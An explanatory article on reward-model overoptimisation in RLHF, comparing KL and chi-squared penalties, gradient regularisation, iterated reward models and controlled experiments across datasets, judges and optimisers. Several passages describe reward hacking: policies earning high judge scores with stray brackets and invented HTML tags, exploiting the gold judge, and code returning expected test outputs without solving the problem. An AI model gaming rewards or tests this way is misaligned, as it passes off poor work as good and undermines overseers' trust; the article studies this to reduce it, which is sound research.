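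This gives 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000, 8.0 for 8,192 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in gold reward, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. A policy can increase its KL divergence through changes unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

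"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used PPO without a KL penalty in every experiment except one, which varied the penalty coefficient $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ made training settle closer to the reference policy. But at any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty's effect on gold reward was "akin to early stopping". The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

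If the penalty only determines where training stops, a developer has to know roughly where the gold reward peaks to choose $\beta$ well. The proxy reward keeps rising past that point, so it can't show where the peak is. The developer needs new judgements of the policy's answers to find the peak, and could use those to stop training at the right moment without a penalty.

DPO also overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward, and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. That curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not fix the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

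### When a few nats buy a huge error

KL divergence increases very little when a policy raises the probability of a very rare answer by a small amount. Suppose a reward model is right about almost everything but overrates one answer in a million by 1,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains 10 points of average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, though its answers are no better than before. If the reward model instead overrates one answer in a trillion by a million points, giving those answers 1% of the time gains 10,000 points with a KL divergence of 0.22 nats, again without improving the answers.

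Errors like these have heavy tails, which means that enormous errors are rare, but a model can make them more often without a large KL divergence from the reference model. If errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 points would be so improbable that giving such answers 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

In 2024 Thomas Kwa and co-authors proved a general version. If the errors are independent of true value and have light tails, weakening the KL penalty leads to better policies. If they have heavy tails, a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy while being no more useful than it. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the result is more a warning about other kinds of reward than an explanation of failures so far. Overoptimisation can also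 happen without heavy tails, as in the bread example, where the largest error is three points.

Cassidy Laidlaw and co-authors argued in 2025 for penalising chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1$$

The argument for it is short. Scale the proxy reward and the true reward so that each has a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's answers, and let $\rho$ be their correlation, which must be positive. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $\pi$ can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

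$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy is guaranteed to have improved. KL divergence can't provide such a guarantee when errors have heavy tails. Giving the one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time produces a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but a $\chi^2$ of about 100. For the one-in-a-trillion answers, $\chi^2$ is about 100 million.

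In the bread example, the best chi-squared penalty produces a policy that gives A 94% of the time and B 6%, for a true value of 0.88 instead of 0.51. A chi-squared penalty makes an answer's probability rise in proportion to its score rather than exponentially, so B gains much less from its extra point. This helps only because the reference policy rarely gives B. If the reference policy gave B, the wrong answer, 69% of the time and the vague answer 1%, always giving B would incur a smaller penalty than always giving A, under either KL or chi-squared.

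### Errors in the penalty itself

Developers can't add up the divergence over every possible answer, so they estimate it from samples. The plain estimate averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. A common alternative with less random variation averages $e^z - z - 1$, where $z = \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi)$.

Both estimates have the right average, but training depends on the gradient. Subtracting the plain estimate from each answer's reward gives the correct update. Adding it to the loss and differentiating it directly gives a gradient that averages zero, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages zero over the policy's own answers, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating the alternative estimate in the same way gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies swapped. That divergence mainly penalises the policy for making the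 reference's usual answers unlikely, and hardly penalises it for making a rare answer common.

Capping the log-ratios adds the clipping error in Tang and colleagues' bound. It also weakens the penalty where the policy has moved furthest. In the bread example with $\beta = 0.25$, B's probability rises from 1% to 64%, a log-ratio of 4.2. A cap of 2 would reduce the measured divergence from 2.6 nats to 1.3.

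### Training without a penalty

A program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes, so the main reason for the penalty disappears. The penalty still slows learning, and a KL budget caps the possible gain even with perfect scores, as the square-root law showed. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while Kimi K2's developers kept it for stability.

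Their own experiments on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show when dropping the KL penalty is safe. They trained two Qwen models with rewards from either an answer checker or a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge. Both setups also rewarded formatting.

| Source of reward | Policy size | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
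| Answer checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the checker, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty. The judge was given the correct answer to every problem and could score only from 1 to 5, but training without a penalty still led to answers full of stray brackets and invented HTML tags that earned high scores. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune $\beta$ for these tests, so a better value might have made the drop smaller or the benefit larger. The results for the larger model also come from single runs.

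A correct checker doesn't prevent every distortion. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a policy trained without a KL penalty improved at every level of difficulty for the first 250 steps. After that it kept improving on the easiest fifth of the questions but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

### Changing the update instead

A KL penalty limits how far training can move the policy from the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues tried to change which high-scoring policy training finds, without changing the reward model.

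One method replaces the reference policy with the current policy every 200 steps, which resets the penalty to zero. In theory, this is equivalent to using a smaller penalty coefficient throughout. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ stages the ideal policy is the original reference times $e^{kr/\beta}$, the same as for a single stage with a coefficient of $\beta/k$.

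In practice the results were very different. The team trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using labels from an 8-billion-parameter gold judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Policy | Before RLHF | DPO | GRPO with a KL penalty | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
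| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.0% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 71.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smallest Pythia model, no fixed $\beta$ matched the resets. Lowering $\beta$ in stages while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much. In one comparison, training with and without resets reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Training evidently doesn't reach the policy in the formula, and how training proceeds affects how accurately the reward model scores the policy's answers.

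Ackermann and colleagues explain this by arguing that overrated answers often sit on narrow peaks in the reward, where a slight change to the policy makes the score drop sharply, while good answers sit on broad plateaus. After each reset in the Pythia run, the gradient grew and the reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers.

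Gradient regularisation steers training towards the plateaus directly by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. To do this, the algorithm takes a tiny trial step, recomputes the gradient on the same answers, and uses the difference between the two gradients to adjust the real step. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

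The team compared the methods on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and tuned each method's strength. GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the training comparisons and also judged the results against reference answers.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
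| Reference resets with a KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

On GSM8K with the LLM judge, gradient regularisation reached 41.0% accuracy for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger one, well above the results with the KL penalty. With the answer checker, it also did better than either alternative. The smaller model reached about the same accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation as with a 4-billion-parameter judge alone, so a better update partly made up for worse feedback.

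The explanation is less well supported than the results. The proof assumes that answers vary continuously and that the policy follows a normal distribution, but neither is true of text. It also doesn't rule out broad plateaus of wrong answers. A general preference for lists might well create one, and gradient regularisation could then make the problem worse. The team put the KL penalty in the loss, where the choice of estimator can distort it, so their KL baseline may be weaker than the penalty in the formula. The same judge supplied the labels and the final verdicts in the AlpacaFarm and summarising experiments, so those experiments can't reveal biases in the labels.

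### Refreshing the reward model

Collecting new comparisons corrects the scores themselves. Iterated RLHF does this in rounds, each time retraining the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers. In the bread example, if B became common, annotators would see it and could mark it down.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If $k$ rounds share a total distance $d$ equally and each round starts on a fresh copy of the curve, the final gold reward is higher by

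$$b\,d\log k$$

The formula also implies that four rounds would gain four times as much as one if each round stopped at its own peak. Gao and colleagues expected their assumptions to fail at some point.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round and the gold reward rose, but for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds. A little overoptimisation remained after the fourth round with every method tested.

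Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. Restarting also means the distances don't accumulate across rounds as Gao and colleagues assumed they would, so the tapering gains are only indirect evidence against their formula.

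Some of the improvement may have come from more data rather than fresher data. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, so the last reward model in the best version trained on four times as many comparisons as the first. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 comparisons were too few to train a useful reward model. A fairer test would give another reward model the same total number of comparisons, all from the original policy.

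### Is the penalty only a last resort?

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge". They argue that it is better to correct the reward, because restricting the optimiser to a smaller set of policies still leaves it maximising a wrong score.

The bread example supports the first half of this. No choice of $\beta$ gets more than about half of the available value, because B keeps its inflated score throughout. But Ackermann and colleagues' results count against the second half. Their reference resets raised the smallest Pythia model's win rate from 62% to 78% with the same reward model and no new labels, so a wrong score can evidently lead to much better policies than a KL penalty produces.

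The correction that Wang, Liu and Blanchet propose doesn't use new labels either. Their method looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all sets of scores within a certain distance of the proxy's, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one for those scores. In training, this becomes a bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy seldom gives. On a small Qwen model, the method's gold reward peaked at 1.43 above the starting point, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. None of the methods compared used an explicit KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether the correction is better than one. The most successful version also allows for larger errors in the proxy's scores as KL divergence from the reference policy grows, so it still relies on KL divergence as a sign that the scores may be wrong.

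The exact solution to their problem would fail on the bread question. It always makes the highest-scoring answer at least as likely as any other, so B would be at least as common as A, and the average true value could not rise above zero. The reference policy averages 0.29, and the best KL penalty raises this to 0.51. Real training starts from the reference policy and may stop before it reaches the exact solution. But the KL penalty does better here because it takes into account that the reference policy hardly ever gave answer B, which the scores don't reflect.

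Wang, Liu and Blanchet's emphasis on correcting the reward with better feedback looks right. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the AlpacaFarm experiment for the 1.5-billion-parameter model three times, each time with a new starting policy and reward model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, but the win rate with the KL penalty alone ranged from 25.1% to 38.5% across the repeats. The highest rate came with the most accurate reward model. It was more than nine points above any result from resets or gradient regularisation in the other two repeats, though differences between the starting policies may explain part of the gap.

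## Experiments that changed one stage and held the others fixed

Ackermann and colleagues' repeats changed the starting policy and the reward model together. Other teams have started from a single model and changed one stage at a time.

### Fourteen datasets and two algorithms

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model built on Llama 2. It was a strong open model at the time, but it is small and old by 2026 standards, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models. They scored models on 11 benchmarks, grouped these into factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and averaged the six group scores. Tülu 2 averaged 56.8 before any preference training.

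This model was trained with DPO separately on each of 14 public datasets. The table gives ten of the results, and the other four fell between 56.9 and 57.2.

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Comparisons | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | AI model | 180,099 | 59.2 |
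| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Users of the site | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Users of the site | 34,269 | 51.5 |

The number of comparisons explains little of the difference between datasets. Training on HelpSteer worked as well as training on HH-RLHF, with about one-seventeenth as many comparisons. Training mostly changed truthfulness and instruction following, while factuality scores stayed between 54.7 and 55.7 for every dataset.

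The lowest average, 51.5, is mainly due to the safety score, which fell from 91.8 to 58.1 after training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The same data raised instruction following by 6.5 points, and if safety had not changed, the average would have been 57.2, slightly above the starting model's. So the dataset's last place depends on how much weight the developer gives to safety, which is a choice about the target.

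Changing the dataset changes the prompts, answers and labels together. The two versions of UltraFeedback allow a narrower comparison because they share the same prompts and answers. One version picks the preferred answer by GPT-4's overall rating, and the other by the average of its ratings on separate qualities. The version using the average scored 0.7 points higher. The team also trained on subsets of 10,000 comparisons with answers from strong, middling or weak models, which averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively. They conclude that the choice of preferred answer matters more than the quality of the answers, though neither made much difference on these figures.

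To compare algorithms, they trained with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, after cutting the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons. They trained PPO's reward model on the same comparisons that DPO used and drew PPO's prompts from the same dataset.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
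| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate ratings | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points over DPO was statistically significant, but the differences in individual categories were larger and partly cancelled out. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also used far more compute for the same number of labels. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days to train the policy, plus about ten hours for the reward model, while DPO took nine hours.

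### Why a range and a gap are on different scales

Ivison and colleagues rank the data as the most important choice, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts for policy training. The averages for the 14 datasets span 9.5 points, nearly 14 times PPO's lead over DPO, but this ratio does not by itself show that data matters 14 times as much as the algorithm.

But 9.5 is the difference between the best and worst of 14 options, and such a range tends to grow with the number of options. If all the scores came from the same normal distribution, the range of 14 scores would average about three times the gap between two. Random variation between training runs also widens the range, because the best and worst results often reflect good and bad luck, whereas averaging PPO's lead over five datasets reduces the effect of that variation.

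The average gap between two datasets is a fairer comparison. For two picked at random from the 14, that gap is 2.5 points, between three and four times PPO's lead. The choice of dataset still matters more than the choice of optimiser, but by much less than the range suggests.

Both figures also depend on what the researchers chose to include. A dataset with random labels would have widened the range, and a badly tuned version of PPO would have widened the gap between algorithms. Mahadik and colleagues found that the wrong settings for DPO can leave a model worse than before training. Ivison and colleagues chose their settings in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and used them for every dataset, which may have favoured those two datasets. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings in the winning dataset and judged one of their tests of instruction following, so part of the gain on that test may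 come from matching GPT-4's preferences.

The possible gain also depends on where a developer starts. Training on HH-RLHF with DPO gives an average of 57.8. Switching to PPO adds 0.1 points, switching to UltraFeedback adds 3.2, and doing both adds 4.4. A developer who already trains on UltraFeedback with DPO would gain nothing from the other datasets on the list, but would gain 1.2 points from PPO. The five datasets still rank in the same order under both algorithms, and their averages span 6.3 points each time, so UltraFeedback is the best of the five with either algorithm.

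### Better reward models, similar policies

In the next set of runs, Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and changed the reward model. They trained reward models with 13 billion or 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 comparisons. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, used it to pick the best of 16 answers, and then trained a policy with it.

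| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Average after PPO | School maths after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The best-of-16 average leaves out some of the tests, so it can't be compared with the scores after PPO. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points, but the policy did slightly worse. Only the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average, by 0.6 points, and most of that gain came from maths. Malik and colleagues later found a similar plateau with a different group of reward models.

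PPO may have failed to use the better scores, or UltraFeedback's prompts, on which all four policies trained, may have included too little maths for a reward model's knowledge of it to make much difference. The team tested the second explanation by training on prompts from the same source as the maths test. With the 70-billion-parameter reward models, the share of correct answers rose from 46% before preference training to as much as 62%. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, possibly because its scores were less accurate on unfamiliar questions. Extra maths prompts therefore helped only when the reward model could grade the answers.

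This didn't carry over to general performance. When the team mixed maths and coding prompts into the full set, the average fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with every reward model.

The optimiser was also hard to hold fixed in these runs. Ivison and colleagues used a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05 with the smaller reward models and 0.0325 with the larger ones, because the best value depended on the reward model. Lowering $\beta$ caused large drops in the average with the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model, while the 70-billion-parameter one did better at a lower value. Using the same $\beta$ throughout would favour the reward models it suited, but tuning $\beta$ for each one, as a developer would, changes the optimiser's settings along with the reward model.

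The best $\beta$ depended on the test as well. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, was highest at the lowest $\beta$, but maths scores had fallen at that setting. Similarly, when training ran for three passes through the prompts instead of one, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept improving, while maths and precise instruction following improved and then declined.

### More samples, larger models and more prompts

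In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to see which parts of RLHF improve with more compute. One group of runs combined two algorithms, two reward model sizes and two numbers of sampled answers per prompt. Before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of maths, science, coding and general knowledge.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
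|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 9 billion | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Averaged over the other settings, the two algorithms' scores differ by less than 0.1 points. The larger reward model adds about one point, and using 16 answers instead of four adds about half a point. The larger reward model adds 1.4 points with four answers but only 0.7 with 16. The paper gives no error bars for these scores, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

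This is good evidence that PPO and GRPO performed alike in this setting, but it covers a narrow range of algorithms, since both learn from answers generated during training. Hou and colleagues also had to shrink GRPO's negative rewards to keep training stable. GRPO's test scores were much the same as PPO's, although it moved further from the reference policy and produced longer answers.

Increasing the number of answers sampled per prompt from one to four gave most of the benefit of extra samples. Scores on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of general chat, dropped significantly with 16 answers. The smaller reward model did better than the larger one on that test. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model had overfitted noise in the human preferences, which would explain why the larger model helped with reasoning but not with chat.

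During training on more than 200,000 prompts, the proxy reward kept rising, but test scores improved early and then barely moved. Larger policies gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average reasoning score by 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. The larger policy may have had less left to learn, or the reward model may have been too weak to score its better answers accurately.

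Another result from Hou and colleagues suggests that the optimiser was limiting the policy. As the number of answers grew, best-of-N improved reasoning scores much more than PPO did with the same reward model. The policy could therefore sometimes produce better answers and the reward model could often pick them out, but training didn't make the policy give them reliably. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that policy training has room to improve. The comparison isn't quite even, since best-of-N uses N times as much compute for every answer it gives. It also chooses among the original policy's answers, which the reward model probably scores more accurately than the answers PPO moves towards.

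Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the effect of using more prompts for policy training at ByteDance. They added five million new prompts to an existing one million and trained with PPO, but the model did no better than with the original set. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

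To find out why, they checked the reward model's scores for the policy's answers to the new prompts. The model compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several sampled answers for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the answers, they found many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference.

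They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, and trained on coding and maths before everything else. This raised average test scores by 1.1 to 1.4 points, across models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters and two sets of tests. Human graders' average score for the larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. On the harder set of tests, selecting prompts accounted for 1.1 points of the larger model's gain, and training on coding and maths first added 0.3. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

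These gains needed no new human judgements or algorithm, so they could be credited to better data. They are also evidence that the reward was the bottleneck, because the selection worked by avoiding prompts on which the reward model was easy to exploit. With a more accurate reward model, the discarded prompts might have been useful.

### Changing only the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed the judge and kept the rest of the training almost identical. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The team trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of its judgements. Some of these judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and wrote out their reasoning before scoring.

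Each judge then supplied the reward for GRPO. The team trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold judge score their answers to 1,000 new prompts. The default runs had no KL penalty. Agreement in the table is a kappa-like measure that allows for graded scores, multiplied by 100.

| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold reward |
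|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimised |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Overoptimised |
| 4 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Overoptimised |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Overoptimised |

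Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. With judges that didn't reason, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but none prevented it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the gold judge for each prompt improved its agreement but didn't prevent the collapse either.

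Agreement was a poor predictor of these outcomes. It was almost equal for the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning and the 8-billion-parameter judge that had not, yet the gold reward kept rising with the first and fell with the second. Reasoning did not always prevent overoptimisation, which also occurred with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less severely than with its counterpart that gave scores immediately. An 8-billion-parameter judge that had learned from very short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens instead of 982, also did worse.

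The team also varied the optimiser's KL coefficient, setting $\beta$ to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy overoptimised at every value, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward. The sweep covered only one judge, the 14-billion-parameter one without reasoning, and one policy, a Llama model.

Changing the judge altered the outcome, while changing $\beta$ a hundredfold did not. However, Liu and colleagues found that the best-scoring policies had learned to exploit the gold judge itself. The gold reward is therefore not a reliable measure of quality, so these results are not strong evidence that the feedback is the bottleneck.

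So their high gold rewards don't show that reasoning judges lead to better answers. The experiment does show that the choice of judge determined which behaviour GRPO reinforced, and that the judges without reasoning failed even by the gold judge's standard. Imitating the gold judge's reasoning may have reduced one of the four causes of a shortfall, the error from a misfitted score, but the labels were wrong too. A judge that copies the gold judge more closely may also copy its weaknesses, which would explain why the resulting policies scored so well with both judges.

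The optimiser also affected the result, because the gold reward under the reasoning judges rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. If every run had stopped at step 600, the reasoning judges would have looked much less impressive, and the problem with the gold judge might have gone unnoticed.

### When a program checks the answer

Developers use the same optimisers, PPO and GRPO, both with learned reward models and with programs that check answers. If these optimisers improve a policy for longer when the reward is exact, they can't be what ends the improvement earlier when the reward is learned.

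Shen and colleagues saw this pattern in their own training. They scored some tasks with programs, such as a sandbox that runs code, some with a reward model that had a known solution to compare against, and some with a reward model that had none.

| Source of reward | How long test scores improved |
|---|---|
| Program that checks the answer | Throughout training |
| Reward model with a known solution | Until about step 2,800 |
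| Reward model without a known solution | Until about step 2,100, then declined |

The three groups also contained different tasks. A program can mark code or maths, while creative writing usually has no known solution, so the policy may have had more left to learn in coding than in writing. Coding problems also produce partly correct answers and near misses that differ in small details, and Shen and colleagues found that programs distinguished between such answers better than their reward models did. The order in the table could therefore reflect the tasks as much as the accuracy of the rewards.

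Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on school maths avoid this problem by using the same questions with both kinds of reward. Without a KL penalty, their larger policy improved with an answer checker and collapsed with an LLM judge, which supports the claim that the reward caused the collapse. But gradient regularisation recovered most of the lost accuracy with the same judge, so the collapse also depended on the update. The best optimiser settings depend on the reward, so comparing the best run with each kind of reward also compares two optimisers.

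Checkable rewards can also be exploited. A program can pass a fixed set of tests by returning the expected outputs for those inputs without solving the general problem. Shen and colleagues say that any reward model short of a perfect verifier can be exploited, and a set of tests is rarely a perfect verifier. Their human graders scored the improved model's coding answers higher on average but also noticed more frequent problems with how its code displayed, which tests would not detect.

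## How to design an experiment that separates the causes

Ivison and colleagues crossed five datasets with two algorithms, and Hou and colleagues crossed two reward models with two algorithms. Every dataset, reward model and algorithm they tried had flaws, so their results show which option was better but not how much of the shortfall each stage caused. Researchers who simulate the annotators can measure this, because they know the annotators' exact preferences and can replace any stage with a nearly perfect version.

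### A population with known preferences

The laboratory could take several large reward models or prompted LLM judges and treat each as a group of people. Let $u_k(x,y)$ be an answer's utility to group $k$, and $w_k$ that group's share of the population. If the laboratory wants to maximise average utility, the intended score is

$$u(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,u_k(x,y)$$

The simulation then needs realistic mistakes. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of labels always go to the longer answer and a share $\epsilon$ of the rest flip at random. The chance that a simulated annotator prefers A to B is

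$$P(A \succ B) = \lambda L + (1-\lambda)\sum_k w_k\big[(1-\epsilon)\,p_k + \epsilon\,(1-p_k)\big]$$

where $p_k = \sigma\big(u_k(x,A)-u_k(x,B)\big)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability for group $k$, and $L$ is 1 if A is the longer answer and 0 otherwise. The ordinary run draws perhaps 100,000 comparisons this way, trains a small reward model on them, and trains a policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

| Stage | Ordinary version | Ideal version |
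|---|---|---|
| Labels | Some flips and some bias towards length | $\epsilon = \lambda = 0$ |
| Aggregation | Pooled choices of all groups | Every annotator chooses by the average utility $u$ |
| Reward model | Small model trained on 100,000 comparisons | Exact fit to unlimited comparisons |
| Optimiser | PPO | Best-of-N or reweighting at the same KL divergence |

Ideal labels should still include some variation, because perfectly consistent choices would hide how strongly people felt and so change the aggregation too.

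The simplest ideal reward is the gold reward $u$. It removes the errors of all three feedback stages at once, so the laboratory can use it to measure their combined effect. To isolate the reward model, the laboratory needs the scores that unlimited comparisons of the existing kind would produce. It can calculate these from a stored set of answers to each prompt, by choosing scores that make each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, the condition behind the Borda count. When PPO produces a new answer, the stored scores stay fixed, so a computer only has to find the new answer's score, which it can do quickly.

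For near-exact optimisation, the laboratory can copy Aouad and colleagues, who reweighted a pool of 8,192 answers to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence directly on the pool. The same pool gives the best-of-N result for every N. If we rank $S$ answers from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, the answer in position $i$ wins a random draw of $N$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{S}{N}$$

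because the other $N-1$ answers must all come from the $i-1$ below it. With four answers and $N=2$, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the gold reward with these weights uses every possible draw, so the estimate is much less noisy than one based on a few draws.

This method only works close to the reference policy. A pool of 8,192 answers can't represent a KL divergence above $\log 8192$, or 9 nats. Wolf and colleagues found the clearest differences between their PPO policies at 50 to 200 nats, and matching a policy at 100 nats could take around $10^{43}$ answers. The laboratory would have to compare the optimisers early in training, or with a KL penalty strong enough to keep PPO within a few nats.

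### What each explanation predicts

Each column below assumes that one stage causes most of the shortfall.

| Replacement | Labels | Aggregation | Reward model | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free labels | Large gain | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Average utility as the target | Little change | Large gain | Little change | Little change |
| Exact fit to the existing labels | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss | Large gain | Little change |
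| Gold reward | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain | Little change |
| Near-exact optimisation | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss | Little change or a loss | Large gain |

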